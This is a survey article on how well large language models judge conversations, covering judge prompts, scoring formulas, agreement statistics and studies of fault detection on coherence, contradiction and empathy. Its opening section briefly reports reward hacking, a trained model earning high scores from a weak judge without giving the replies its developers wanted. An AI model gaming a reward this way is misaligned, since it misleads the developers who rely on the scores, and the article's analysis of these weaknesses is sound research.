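# How well large language models judge conversations: coherence, contradiction, empathy and engagement

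## What it means for a language model to judge a conversation

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to score, label or compare conversations. The conversations are usually between a person and a dialogue system (a chatbot or voice assistant). The judge's verdict is used in place of a human rater's, mainly because it costs less. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) reports a cost of about $0.02 for a model to check one conversation for one kind of fault, compared with $0.29 to $1.96 for human annotators.

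Developers use judges' verdicts to score training data, decide whether a new model is fit for release, and rank checkpoints (the versions of a model saved during training), according to *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) suggests that judges could also help oversee companion chatbots. A judge's score can also serve as the training signal itself. A judge's errors probably matter most in this use, because the model in training adapts to them. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a model trained this way. The strongest judge tested in that paper, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human raters at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Because of cost, the researchers trained with a much smaller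 judge, and they give examples of reward hacking, in which the trained model earns high scores without giving the replies its developers wanted.

### Why word overlap gave way

Before LLM judges, researchers often scored a chatbot's reply by counting the words it shared with a human-written reference reply, using measures such as BLEU, which was borrowed from machine translation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) showed why this fails for dialogue. In its example, one friend suggests a film. The recorded reply declines and suggests something active, while the chatbot's reply agrees and names a film that has just come out. Both replies are sensible, but the chatbot scores zero because they share no words. On Twitter conversations, the best overlap measure reached a rank correlation of 0.36 with human ratings. On technical-support chats, no measure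 had a correlation distinguishable from zero, although two halves of the human rating panel correlated with each other at about 0.95.

An LLM can judge a conversation without a reference reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result did much to popularize LLM judges. But it measures agreement on which of two assistants people liked better overall, and a judge could match those preferences well while missing most contradictions.

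### The procedure

The prompt that Finch, Paek and Choi used to have a language model judge a conversation starts with the transcript so far, with numbered turns and speaker names. It then contains a question about one fault, such as whether the next reply is a self-contradiction, followed by the reply itself and a definition of the fault. The definition of self-contradiction includes a statement that is extremely implausible given what the speaker said before, but not a factual error about the world or a conflict with the other speaker. The prompt ends with an instruction to write out some reasoning and then a yes-or-no decision. A small program reads the decision line and stores the label.

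Much of the result depends on rarely publicized details of how the researchers prompted the model and processed its answers. When they asked for labels on every reply in a conversation at once, the model often labeled only some of them, so they switched to one reply per request. Instructions that worked for human annotators did not work for the model, so the researchers rewrote them. They set the temperature to zero because higher settings, which make the output more random, gave unstable labels for the same input. Their program counted any decision other than "yes" as a no, so a garbled answer was recorded as finding no problem. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) replaced unusable answers with randomly drawn labels. Both choices are acceptable, but they push the error figures in different directions.

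For a graded score, the prompt also needs a scale. In *OPENLGAUGE*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) describe the lowest and highest points of their scale and use words from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent", on the intuition that models handle adjectives better than numbers. Models tend to confuse one quality with another, so the prompt includes rules for sticking to the one being judged. The judge must also mark and explain the faulty stretches of text, and it can give less than full marks only if it marks at least one. Written reasoning of this kind makes a verdict easier to check, but it is less clear whether it makes the verdict more accurate. Bavaresco and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning across 20 datasets and found no systematic gain.

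There is more than one way to get a number out of a judge. The obvious one is to read the digit that the model writes. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, did so with the proprietary models they tested, running each prompt five times and averaging. For open models, which followed instructions less reliably, they posed a yes-or-no question and looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers. The score was P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). A method named G-Eval, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, applies the same idea to a five-point scale:

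score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Here p(4) is the probability that the model gives to the answer "4", after rescaling so that the five probabilities sum to one. A model that puts 0.3 on "3", 0.6 on "4" and 0.1 on "5" produces a score of 3.8, whereas the written digit would be 4.

### Kinds of judgment

A turn-level judgment assesses one reply in its context, while a dialogue-level judgment assesses the whole conversation. Turn-level judging shows where a fault lies, but it can miss faults that build up slowly, such as a chatbot's habit of returning to the same topic. A dialogue-level judgment made at the end can catch these faults, but *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological evidence that people give extra weight to the beginning and end of what they have seen.

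The form of the answer can also affect how much raters agree and how long they take. On a rating scale, the judge picks a degree ("how consistent was the chatbot, from 1 to 5?"). With a behaviour label, the judge marks yes or no for a defined event ("does this reply contradict something the chatbot said earlier?"). In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had human raters apply both, along with side-by-side comparisons, to 400 conversations with four chatbots. Raters agreed more on most of the behaviour labels, called ABC-Eval, than on most ratings or comparisons. Rating a whole conversation took a median of 2.8 minutes, comparing two took 4.4, applying the final set of behaviour labels took 15.2, and rating every turn on a scale took 19.9.

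Pointwise judging scores each conversation on its own, and pairwise judging picks the better of two. Smith and colleagues tested both with crowdworkers and found neither method better overall. Pairwise judging was better at detecting differences that emerge over several turns, while pointwise judging did well when two models were alike except for a small gap in quality. When an LLM makes pairwise comparisons, it can show position bias, a tendency to favour a text because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by giving LLM judges pairs of nearly equivalent answers and then swapping the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 did so in 24%. To address the bias, they counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders.

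Long conversations worsen the bias toward whichever conversation is shown first. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on recorded conversations of 25 minutes or more, and two of them picked the first conversation about 90% of the time. Another, Qwen3.5-27B, did not have this bias, but comparing conversations in pairs barely improved its accuracy. It separated very good conversations from very poor ones 91.0% of the time in pairs and 90.3% of the time when it scored each alone. On more ordinary pairs, every method was right less than 70% of the time, and always choosing the longer transcript was right 61.3% of the time. Pointwise scores are also hard to compare between judges, because each model uses the scale in its own way and a 7 from one may not mean the same as a 7 from another.

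### Where the reference labels come from

Meta-evaluation tests a judge by comparing its judgments with a reference, such as human annotations. Experts are the most careful annotators and the hardest to recruit. Kumar and colleagues had three experts annotate 200 supportive conversations, and the experts agreed with each other more than crowdworkers did. Crowdworkers are cheaper and supplied much of the existing data. How well a judge performs can depend on which group it is compared with. For graded scores, all the models that Bavaresco and colleagues tested aligned more closely with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. They speculate that this may be because non-experts and models both rely on surface features.

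Participants can also rate their own conversation. Züfle and colleagues used as their reference surveys that strangers filled in after talking to each other. Such ratings are hard to improve on as a measure of enjoyment, since the participants were there. But a judge with only a transcript may lack the evidence behind a participant's rating, and low agreement between the two then reflects the limits of the transcript as much as those of the judge.

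Testing a judge on planted faults almost entirely avoids reliance on opinion. Tang and colleagues generated pairs of conversations from the same source documents and planted one flaw in a single turn of one conversation in each pair. The judge earns credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the faulty turn and the type of fault, so lucky guesses rarely count. But the conversations are artificial, since models wrote them and other models checked them. The team also dropped the items judges found hardest, because a human audit had found labelling errors concentrated there. This may have removed some items that were difficult but correctly labelled. *SIT-Eval* (2026) runs a related check, testing a judge on "golden" tutoring dialogues with known outcomes before using it.

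Some reference labels come from a language model instead of people. Zhang and colleagues used ratings from GPT-4 to fill gaps in their 12 datasets. A high correlation on those portions means that the model being tested agrees with GPT-4, and the correlation would be higher if both models missed the same problems.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies and 5 of them contradict something it said earlier. This rate is realistic, since Finch, Finch and Choi found self-contradictions, partner contradictions and needless repetition in about 5% of replies. Judge A flags nothing. Judge B flags 12 replies, of which 4 are contradictions (hits) and 8 are not (false alarms). It overlooks the fifth contradiction (a miss) and correctly passes the other 87 replies.

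| Statistic | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct passes) / all replies | 95% | 91% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | hits / (hits + misses) | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | correct passes / (correct passes + false alarms) | 100% | 92% |
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | undefined | 33% |
| F1+ | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) | 0 | 0.47 |
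| F1− | 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false alarms + misses) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0 | 0.43 |

Judge A is useless but has the higher accuracy. F1+ combines precision and recall on the faulty replies, F1− does the same for the faultless ones, and only F1+ reveals the problem. The same problem arises in real data. Human annotators marked about 101 of the 1,634 replies in Finch, Paek and Choi's data as self-contradictions, so a judge that flagged nothing would have been about 94% accurate. Both GPT-3.5, the model they tested, and a second human annotator were less accurate than that, at 83.0% and 93.1%. GPT-3.5's precision was 14.6%.

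Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Judge B flags 12% of replies and the reference flags 5%, so two raters flagging replies at random at those rates would agree on 0.12 × 0.05 + 0.88 × 0.95, or about 84%, of replies. The actual agreement of 91% is modestly higher, which gives a kappa of 0.43. For graded scales, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts a three-point disagreement as more serious than a one-point disagreement. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that operate software tools, reports a kappa of 0.68 between judge and humans on whether a task succeeded, and a weighted kappa of 0.53 on five aspects of dialogue quality.

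Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing labels.

Rank correlation compares the order of two sets of scores and ignores their scale. Spearman's version converts both sets to ranks and correlates those. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation on the same data. In a favourable case, *MultiTalk* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on 100 samples of multi-party conversation and found a Spearman correlation of 0.845 and a tau of 0.739 on its general measures.

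A judge can rank conversations tolerably well and still score them inaccurately. In the study by Züfle and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni, reading transcripts, had a Spearman correlation of 0.24 with participants' ratings but an alpha of only 0.07, partly because it scored nearly everything too low. A uniform shift like this doesn't change which of two chatbots ranks higher, but it invalidates any claim about how good either one is.

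All these statistics compare a judge with something outside it, so they concern validity, which is whether the judge measures what it should. Reliability, which is giving the same answer on repeated runs, is separate and much easier to achieve, and Judge A has it perfectly.

### Human disagreement as a ceiling

If two careful people label the same replies differently, no judge can match both. Finch, Paek and Choi handled this by scoring the model against each of two human label sets and averaging the results. The two sets had an F1+ of only 44.3 out of 100 against each other on self-contradiction, so a judge that scored 45 on those labels would be performing at the human level, even though the score looks low. The human level also varies widely between tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated it by comparing single raters with the pooled human labels, and got a kappa of 0.88 on one set of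 chatbot conversations and 0.27 on a set of safety judgments.

A judge's rate of agreement with humans means little unless we also know how often humans agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), judge and humans agreed on 86.7% of items (kappa 0.71), and humans agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which sorts the ways chatbots respond when a user disagrees, reports a kappa of 0.52 between judge and humans and 0.54 between humans. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether a judge can tell that a model has given in to a user's pressure. It reports kappas of 0.405 to 0.469 between judge and humans and 0.395 between humans, and attributes most of the error to ambiguous labels. That may well be right, but the kappa between humans comes from 30 items.

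Similar kappas can also make a model look like a better judge than it is. Two people may differ more or less at random while the model is consistently lenient, and the kappas could still be about the same. The kappas may also be measured against different targets. Kumar and colleagues compared experts with each other in pairs (median weighted kappa 0.58) but compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings (0.60). A median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with, so the model's slightly higher kappa is no evidence that it judges better than an expert.

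## Tests across many kinds of fault

A judge can be good at spotting one kind of fault and poor at another, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest. Several research groups have therefore asked a single judge to look for many kinds of fault in the same conversations. Finch and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and knew of no earlier attempt to have a GPT model label faults in chatbot replies. Current models are far stronger, but the study is unusually well documented, and later researchers have reused its conversations, labels and scoring.

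### Nine labels on 1,634 replies

The conversations came from the ABC-Eval collection, in which university students chatted with four chatbots that predate ChatGPT. Of these conversations, 108, containing 1,634 chatbot replies, have two full sets of labels from trained crowdworkers. Finch and colleagues picked the nine labels that had proved most informative about dialogue quality. Eight describe faults and one, "empathetic", a good quality. GPT-3.5 judged one label at a time. For six of the labels, the researchers also ran specialised classifiers, smaller models trained for one task, such as checking claims against Wikipedia. No classifier existed for the other three.

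| Label | Marked by humans | Marked by GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 precision | GPT-3.5 recall | GPT-3.5 F1+ | Classifier F1+ | Second human F1+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 122 | 146 | 37.7 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 15.9 | 67.8 |
| Irrelevant | 261 | 543 | 30.1 | 62.5 | 40.6 | 27.9 | 54.3 |
| Contradicts common sense | 333 | 219 | 43.8 | 29.1 | 34.9 | none | 55.6 |
| Needless repetition | 129 | 148 | 30.7 | 35.5 | 32.9 | none | 58.7 |
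| Lack of empathy | 231 | 396 | 21.1 | 36.2 | 26.6 | 13.4 | 51.5 |
| Ignores the user | 170 | 696 | 15.5 | 63.4 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| Self-contradiction | 101 | 250 | 14.6 | 35.9 | 20.7 | 31.1 | 44.3 |
| Empathetic | 618 | 146 | 50.7 | 11.9 | 19.3 | 54.2 | 69.7 |
| Partner contradiction | 151 | 79 | 27.2 | 14.2 | 18.6 | none | 48.8 |

GPT-3.5 scored below the second human on every label, reaching between a quarter and three quarters of the human F1+. It did better than the specialised classifiers on factual errors, irrelevance and lack of empathy, about as well on ignoring the user, and worse on self-contradiction.

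It also scores far below the classifier on empathetic replies, but this comparison is misleading because the classifier called 1,343 of the 1,634 replies empathetic, while humans marked only 618. A judge that called every reply empathetic would have an F1+ of 54.9, slightly above the classifier's 54.2. A judge that flags nothing gets a low F1+, but one that flags nearly everything can score well when the quality is common.

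In the self-contradiction row, GPT-3.5's low F1+ reflects both false alarms and misses. The model flagged 250 replies with a precision of 14.6%, so about 36 flags matched a human mark and about 214 were false alarms. It missed about 65 of the 101 or so replies that humans had marked. (The study gives the precision, recall and number of flags, and the other counts follow from them.) Flagging 250 replies at random would have produced about 15 matches, so the model did better than chance. The two sets of human labels had only about 45 self-contradictions in common, but this is much better agreement than the model's 36 matches because each set contained only about 101 marks, compared with the model's 250 flags.

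Accuracy hides all of this for other labels as well as for self-contradiction. GPT-3.5 was less accurate than a judge that always answers "no" on eight of the nine labels, and level with it on the ninth, "empathetic". Even the second human was less than three percentage points more accurate than that judge on any fault, and was slightly less accurate than it on both kinds of contradiction.

GPT-3.5 overreported some faults and underreported others. It flagged four times as many cases as humans did of the chatbot ignoring the user, but only about half as many partner contradictions. It flagged repetition 148 times and humans flagged it 129 times, but only about 45 of its flags were on replies that humans had marked. A judge's total can therefore be close to the human total even when most of its flags are on the wrong replies.

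### Where the reasoning went wrong

GPT-3.5 was prompted to write out its reasoning before each decision, so the researchers could look for the causes of its disagreements with humans. They took 40 disagreements for each label and sorted the mistakes in the reasoning into 17 types. The most common type, at 23%, was inexperience with ordinary life. In one case, a user said they had no trip planned, the chatbot wished them a wonderful trip, and GPT-3.5 treated this as politeness.

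Forgetting the history accounted for 14%. In one case, a user mentioned having a younger brother, and two turns later the chatbot asked whether the user was older than the brother. GPT-3.5 judged this to be a new, unanswered question. Stretching the definition accounted for another 14%. When a chatbot called a little-known dormitory the largest in Chicago, GPT-3.5 marked a violation of common sense, although few people know anything about Chicago dormitories and factual matters had a separate label.

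Confusing the speakers was less common, at 4%, but it is especially damaging when detecting contradictions. In one conversation, the user said that life was returning to normal after the pandemic, and the chatbot asked how long it would be until the pandemic was over. GPT-3.5 attributed the user's remark to the chatbot and reported a self-contradiction. GPT-3.5 also missed a real contradiction, in which a chatbot said it had never heard of a singer and then praised the sound of her latest album.

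Another 5% of the mistakes involved conversational norms. One chatbot greeted a user and immediately asked if they were dating anyone, which GPT-3.5 called irrelevant and abrupt. The researchers count this as an error because conversations have to start with some topic, but many people would agree with GPT-3.5. The researchers treat the human label as correct throughout, yet the two sets of human labels often conflicted, so some of the judgments counted as errors are probably defensible. GPT-3.5's written reasoning also may not be what produced its decisions, and in 2% of cases the reasoning contradicted the decision.

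Finch and colleagues suggested three remedies but did not test them. The first was to show the judge only the last few turns, so that it would not lose its place in the conversation. This might help with relevance, but it would remove the evidence needed to catch a contradiction with something said much earlier. The second, for contradictions and repetition, was to compare the reply with each earlier turn separately. The third was to add examples to the prompt that target the model's typical mistakes. The choice of examples would matter, because the model had performed worse when the researchers tried the ones used to train human annotators.

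### The same conversations with GPT-4o

*Dialogue You Can Trust* (Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, using the same 108 conversations and prompts but leaving out the two empathy labels. It reports that GPT-4o was about as accurate as humans overall (p = 0.98 for the difference) and significantly more accurate than GPT-3.5.

The comparison with humans is much weaker than it sounds because the scoring favored the model. When the two human labels for a reply conflicted, the scoring used whichever one matched the model, so the model was automatically right on every reply where the humans disagreed. Those same replies all counted against the humans, because the human benchmark was the rate at which the two agreed.

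The last column of the table shows how a judge that never flags anything would do under this rule, based on Finch's published figures. Such a judge would be wrong only on replies that both humans had marked.

| Label | GPT-4o compared with humans | GPT-4o compared with GPT-3.5 | Agreement between humans | Judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | lower (p = 0.0006) | no clear difference (p = 0.15) | 95.2% | 94.9% |
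| Needless repetition | no clear difference (p = 0.70) | no clear difference (p = 0.21) | 93.5% | 95.4% |
| Ignores the user | lower (p < 0.0001) | higher (p < 0.0001) | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| Irrelevant | higher (p = 0.004) | higher (p < 0.0001) | 85.4% | 91.3% |
| Contradicts common sense | higher (p < 0.0001) | no clear difference (p = 0.28) | 81.9% | 88.7% |
| Partner contradiction | no clear difference (p = 0.23) | no clear difference (p = 0.27) | 90.5% | 95.5% |
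| Self-contradiction | no clear difference (p = 0.52) | higher (p < 0.0001) | 93.1% | 97.3% |

On six of the seven labels, a judge that never flags anything would beat the human benchmark. Matching or beating that benchmark is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o can find faults.

GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-3.5 is more informative, since both models benefited from the same rule. GPT-4o was significantly better at three of the seven labels: ignoring the user, irrelevance and self-contradiction. These are also the three that GPT-3.5 had overused most, so a model could improve on them just by flagging less often. GPT-4o may well also be better at telling faulty replies from good ones, but the paper reports only accuracy, and showing this would take F1+ or at least a count of GPT-4o's flags.

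GPT-4o's accuracy on the redundancy and self-contradiction labels was statistically indistinguishable from the humans', so the results don't support Ebubechukwu and colleagues' conclusion that it also struggles with these faults. It did significantly worse than humans only at identifying factual errors and responses that ignored the user.

In a separate experiment, GPT-4o wrote short group discussions on six topics, and then a next reply with a set level of some quality, from 0% to 100%. Thirty-three people rated the replies, each for one quality, and so did GPT-4o. The average human and model ratings correlated at 0.99 for coherence, 0.99 for contribution to the goal of the discussion, 0.95 for innovation and 0.87 for concreteness. The correlations are this high partly because the ratings were averaged over several people, and partly because the material was easy to judge. For example, the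 incoherent reply in a discussion of biotechnology ethics was a remark about how dolphins sleep. Despite their high correlation, the human and model ratings for innovation differed significantly in level (p = 0.0002).

### Newer chatbots in six languages

The chatbots in ABC-Eval made blunders that newer ones rarely make. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) builds a test from more recent systems, in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Language models played both sides of every conversation. Eight openly available models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, played the chatbot. GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 27B played the user, given a scene, a persona, a mood and a country. A third model checked each user turn and sent unnatural ones back for rewriting. This produced 38,400 conversations of up to ten turns, of which the researchers kept 35,927.

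GPT-4.1 then searched all of these conversations for eight faults: unintelligible text, unsafe content, lack of empathy, lack of common sense, repetition, incoherence, irrelevance and factual error. It found few, and in every language except German it gave more than 80% of conversations the top mark of 5. A random sample would therefore have contained too few faults to test a judge. For each language, the researchers instead took one clean conversation from each pairing of simulated user and chatbot, then went through the list of faults and picked conversations in which GPT-4.1 had reported them, until they had 100.

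Annotators with training in linguistics labelled the 600 conversations, with two annotators for each language except German and Spanish, which had one each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was high on factual errors (0.74 to 0.84, depending on the language), which they could check by looking things up. It was lower on common sense (0.42 to 0.66), lack of empathy (0.39 to 0.54), irrelevance (0.26 to 0.45) and repetition (0.28 to 0.40). In interviews afterwards, several annotators attributed the disagreements they discussed to personal opinion.

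Six judges received the annotators' guidelines word for word. Their scores for overall quality had these rank correlations with the human ratings:

| Judge | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 |
| o3 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 |

These correlations are low, but the human ratings were noisy too. Alpha for overall quality ranged from 0.26 to 0.47, averaging about 0.38. If we treat that average as the reliability of a single rater, even a judge that knew the true quality would correlate at only about 0.61 (the square root of 0.38) with one rater, and about 0.74 with the average of two. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the best judges reached perhaps two thirds to three quarters of the highest correlation possible.

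The judges did worse on specific faults, and disagreement among human annotators explains less of the shortfall. All six judges were good at recognizing conversations without a given fault, with an F1− above 0.8, close to the human level. They were worse at recognizing conversations with the fault. Even the best had an F1+ below 0.4 for lack of empathy, lack of common sense and irrelevance, while human annotators scored considerably higher when compared with each other. On empathy and common sense, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1− above 0.95 and an F1+ below 0.20, which is roughly what a judge that approves almost everything would score. The judges came closer to humans on factual errors and unintelligible text.

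Some of the missed faults are obvious. In one English conversation, the user asked for recent data on religious trends, and the chatbot asked whether the user had seen any figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the conversation 5 out of 5 and praised the chatbot for addressing the user's questions. The human annotator gave it 3.5 because the chatbot had not answered. Another missed fault was in a French conversation, where the chatbot recommended using a spatula or a bread knife to get spilt coffee out of a keyboard.

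Others are more debatable. In a Chinese conversation, a user had just got a driving licence, and the chatbot suggested bars and cocktails to celebrate. GPT-4.1 gave the suggestion a 5. The human gave it a 2 and marked it as unsafe and lacking in common sense, because it might seem to condone drunk driving. Another careful person might not have marked it as either.

The researchers acknowledge several problems with the test, and these affect the results in different ways:

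- **Few positives.** With only 100 conversations per language, some faults hardly occur. The researchers left out confidence intervals for human agreement because the intervals were unstable. Small differences in F1+ between judges, or between languages, therefore mean little.
- **Simulated users.** Language models tend to be cooperative and seldom complain when a chatbot goes wrong. A real user's "that's not what I asked" would give the judge a strong clue, so judges may do better on real conversations than they did here.
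- **Selection by GPT-4.1.** The faults in the sample are mostly ones that GPT-4.1 was able to find in the first place. This probably inflates its recall, and some of its lead over the other judges may come from having chosen the test. Faults that every current model overlooks would mostly be missing, so the true share of faults that judges miss could be higher.

The selection also makes faults much more common in the test than in the full collection. In ordinary use, where faults are rarer, the same judges would raise more false alarms for every real fault they caught. The balance between false alarms and misses also varies a good deal. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), human checks found that GPT-4's mistakes were mostly false alarms. Planting faults, as in RankJudge, avoids having one judge choose the examples for the others, but planted faults may not resemble natural ones.

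### Scoring ten qualities with small judges

Many developers cannot afford to run a large model over every conversation. A 2025 competition tested how well models with fewer than 13 billion parameters could judge conversations on ten qualities, including empathy, trust, relevance, curiosity and non-repetition. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that came second to the organizers' own baseline, a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The entry's scores correlated only modestly with human scores.

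The amount of the conversation shown to the judge mattered slightly more than the choice of model. The team tried the full text, the first or last 40%, the first and last fifths together, and summaries. The best choice depended on the quality being judged. On the validation data, the last 40% worked best for empathy and the full conversation worked best for trust. Some of these differences may be due to chance because there were so few conversations.

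The competition's human scores were also a weak reference. Each conversation was scored by only one person, and most had no score for some of the qualities. In the training data, five qualities were officially scored from 0 to 100, but most scores for four of them were between 6 and 10, which suggests that many annotators used a ten-point scale. The test data used a ten-point scale for those four. The organizers also ranked entries by the absolute value of the correlation, so a judge that put the conversations in exactly the wrong order would have received full marks.

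### Judges tested in 2026

Researchers in 2026 have mostly tested judges because they wanted to use them in other work, so the tests tend to be small, but they cover newer models and a wide range of labels.

The closest successor to the ABC-Eval work is *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026). Five annotators and OpenAI's o4-mini looked for ten kinds of inconsistent or uncollaborative behaviour in 1,080 turns from human conversations and GPT-4.1 simulations. On repetition, o4-mini's counts correlated with human counts at 0.61, higher than the 0.37 between humans. On logical contradiction, the correlation was 0.04, compared with 0.21 between humans. But annotators found only about six contradictions in the whole set and o4-mini found four, so the near-zero correlation could easily be due to chance. The correlations also compare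 how many faults each rater found, so a high value does not guarantee that the raters flagged the same turns.

The most favourable result comes from *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken-dialogue models that can listen and talk at once. Claude Opus 5, reading anonymized transcripts, agreed with the majority of five human experts on 89.3% of 140 items, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 85.0%. The experts agreed with one another on 77% to 88%. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because a majority verdict is easier to match than any single expert's. The choice of judge made little difference to the study's conclusions, since the two judges' scores differed by 0.04 on average and they ranked the tested models in the same order every time.

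How often a judge agrees with humans can depend heavily on how finely the labels divide behaviour. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge had to classify what a chatbot did with its original claim after a user disagreed, using four possible outcomes. The researchers attribute much of the difficulty to the fine distinctions between these outcomes, since human annotators also struggled with them. But even where both humans chose the same outcome, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, so ambiguous cases cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers merged the four outcomes into two, keeping the claim or dropping it, agreement rose to 85.2%, which suggests that most of the judge's disagreements with the humans were about the finer distinctions. On the study's other labels, agreement was between 84% and 96%.

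When judges give graded scores, they often rank systems roughly correctly but get the scores themselves wrong. *EmplifAI* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score Japanese medical conversations written by four models. It gave the strongest, OpenAI's o3-pro, averages between 4.97 and 5 on all seven qualities, including empathy, consistency and harmlessness. Crowdworkers scored the two stronger models lower than the judge did and the two weaker ones slightly higher, but the ranking largely held. The judge's scores correlated significantly with human scores for most of the models but not for o3-pro, as one would expect when nearly every score is a 5 and there is almost no variation to correlate. Such a judge can identify a weak system but can't help a developer find a strong system's worst conversations.

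Scores may cluster less at the top of the scale when conversations are harder. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 70 emotionally or ethically sensitive conversations, which three trained annotators also rated. The model's empathy scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average human rating, and it agreed with people most on empathy and respectful tone. Results on empathy were poor in the six-language test, but the tasks differ. Ranking conversations by empathy is easier than deciding which ones contain a lapse, and averaging three raters' scores removes much of the noise from the human reference.

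Judges can also miss faults with serious consequences. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on voice assistants that carry out tasks for customers. The models' relative assessments often followed the human ones, but their absolute scores did not, and both models recorded far fewer safety events than the human raters did. GPT-5, the newer model, was not better on every measure. It gave assistants credit for partial effort, which helped it judge whether they had reached the customer's goal, but it under-reported risky actions taken without confirmation. GPT-4.1 applied the instructions more literally and did well on precisely specified measures. The human raters disagreed with one another mainly on measures other than safety, so their inconsistency probably doesn't explain the gap in safety events.

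## Judging coherence

Researchers define "coherence" in quite different ways, so a judge's coherence score means little without the prompt behind it. The rubric in *Model vs. User* (2026) awards 85 to 100 points to a reply that is fluent, grammatical and logically organized, even if it is short. The rubric marks down replies that are off topic or don't answer the question, but it does not otherwise cover how a reply fits the conversation. *SKG-Eval* (2026) includes two judge prompts, one defining a coherent reply as consistent and logically structured in itself and the other as one that follows from the user's latest message. Both prompts give the judge only that message and the reply, so the judge cannot tell whether the chatbot has lost track of something from earlier in the conversation.

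### Local and global coherence

A reply is fluent if it is well-formed language, which a judge can check without reading anything else. It is relevant if it is about the subject under discussion. It is locally coherent if it also works as the next turn in the conversation, for instance by answering the question just before it. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, give the example of two thirsty people who decide to get a drink, one of whom asks what the other wants. Repeating the question back would be fluent and relevant, but not locally coherent, because it would not answer the question.

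Global coherence is whether the conversation makes sense as a whole, and it can fail even when every reply is locally coherent. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her plan a dinner for her father's seventieth birthday. The chatbot asks what he likes to eat, and she says fish stew. It replies that Portugal has wonderful fish stews and asks if she has been there. She says she once spent a weekend in Porto. It remarks on Porto's bridges and asks whether she enjoys architecture. She says she does, and it recommends a documentary about bridges. Every reply is fluent and follows naturally from her last message, but the conversation has lost its purpose and she still has no plan for the dinner. It is hard to say which reply was the mistake, because people often digress and then come back to the point.

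It is unclear how common such failures are. In a keynote at SIGDIAL (2025), a conference on dialogue research, Chris Welty argued that most bad conversations contain a single turn where something identifiable went wrong, such as forgetting what the user said, so checking turn by turn is practical. He considers it far from obvious whether there are failures that cannot be found in any single turn. The birthday dinner seems to be such a failure, though someone could reasonably blame the documentary or the first question about Portugal.

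Some researchers measure the two kinds of coherence separately. For *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, three annotators marked whether each of 125 user messages followed from the conversation so far, while an automated score from 1 to 5 covered the conversation as a whole. Others calculate the global score from the local ones. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) defines the coherence of a conversation with N utterances as an average:

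coherence = (s₂ + s₃ + … + s_N) / (N − 1)

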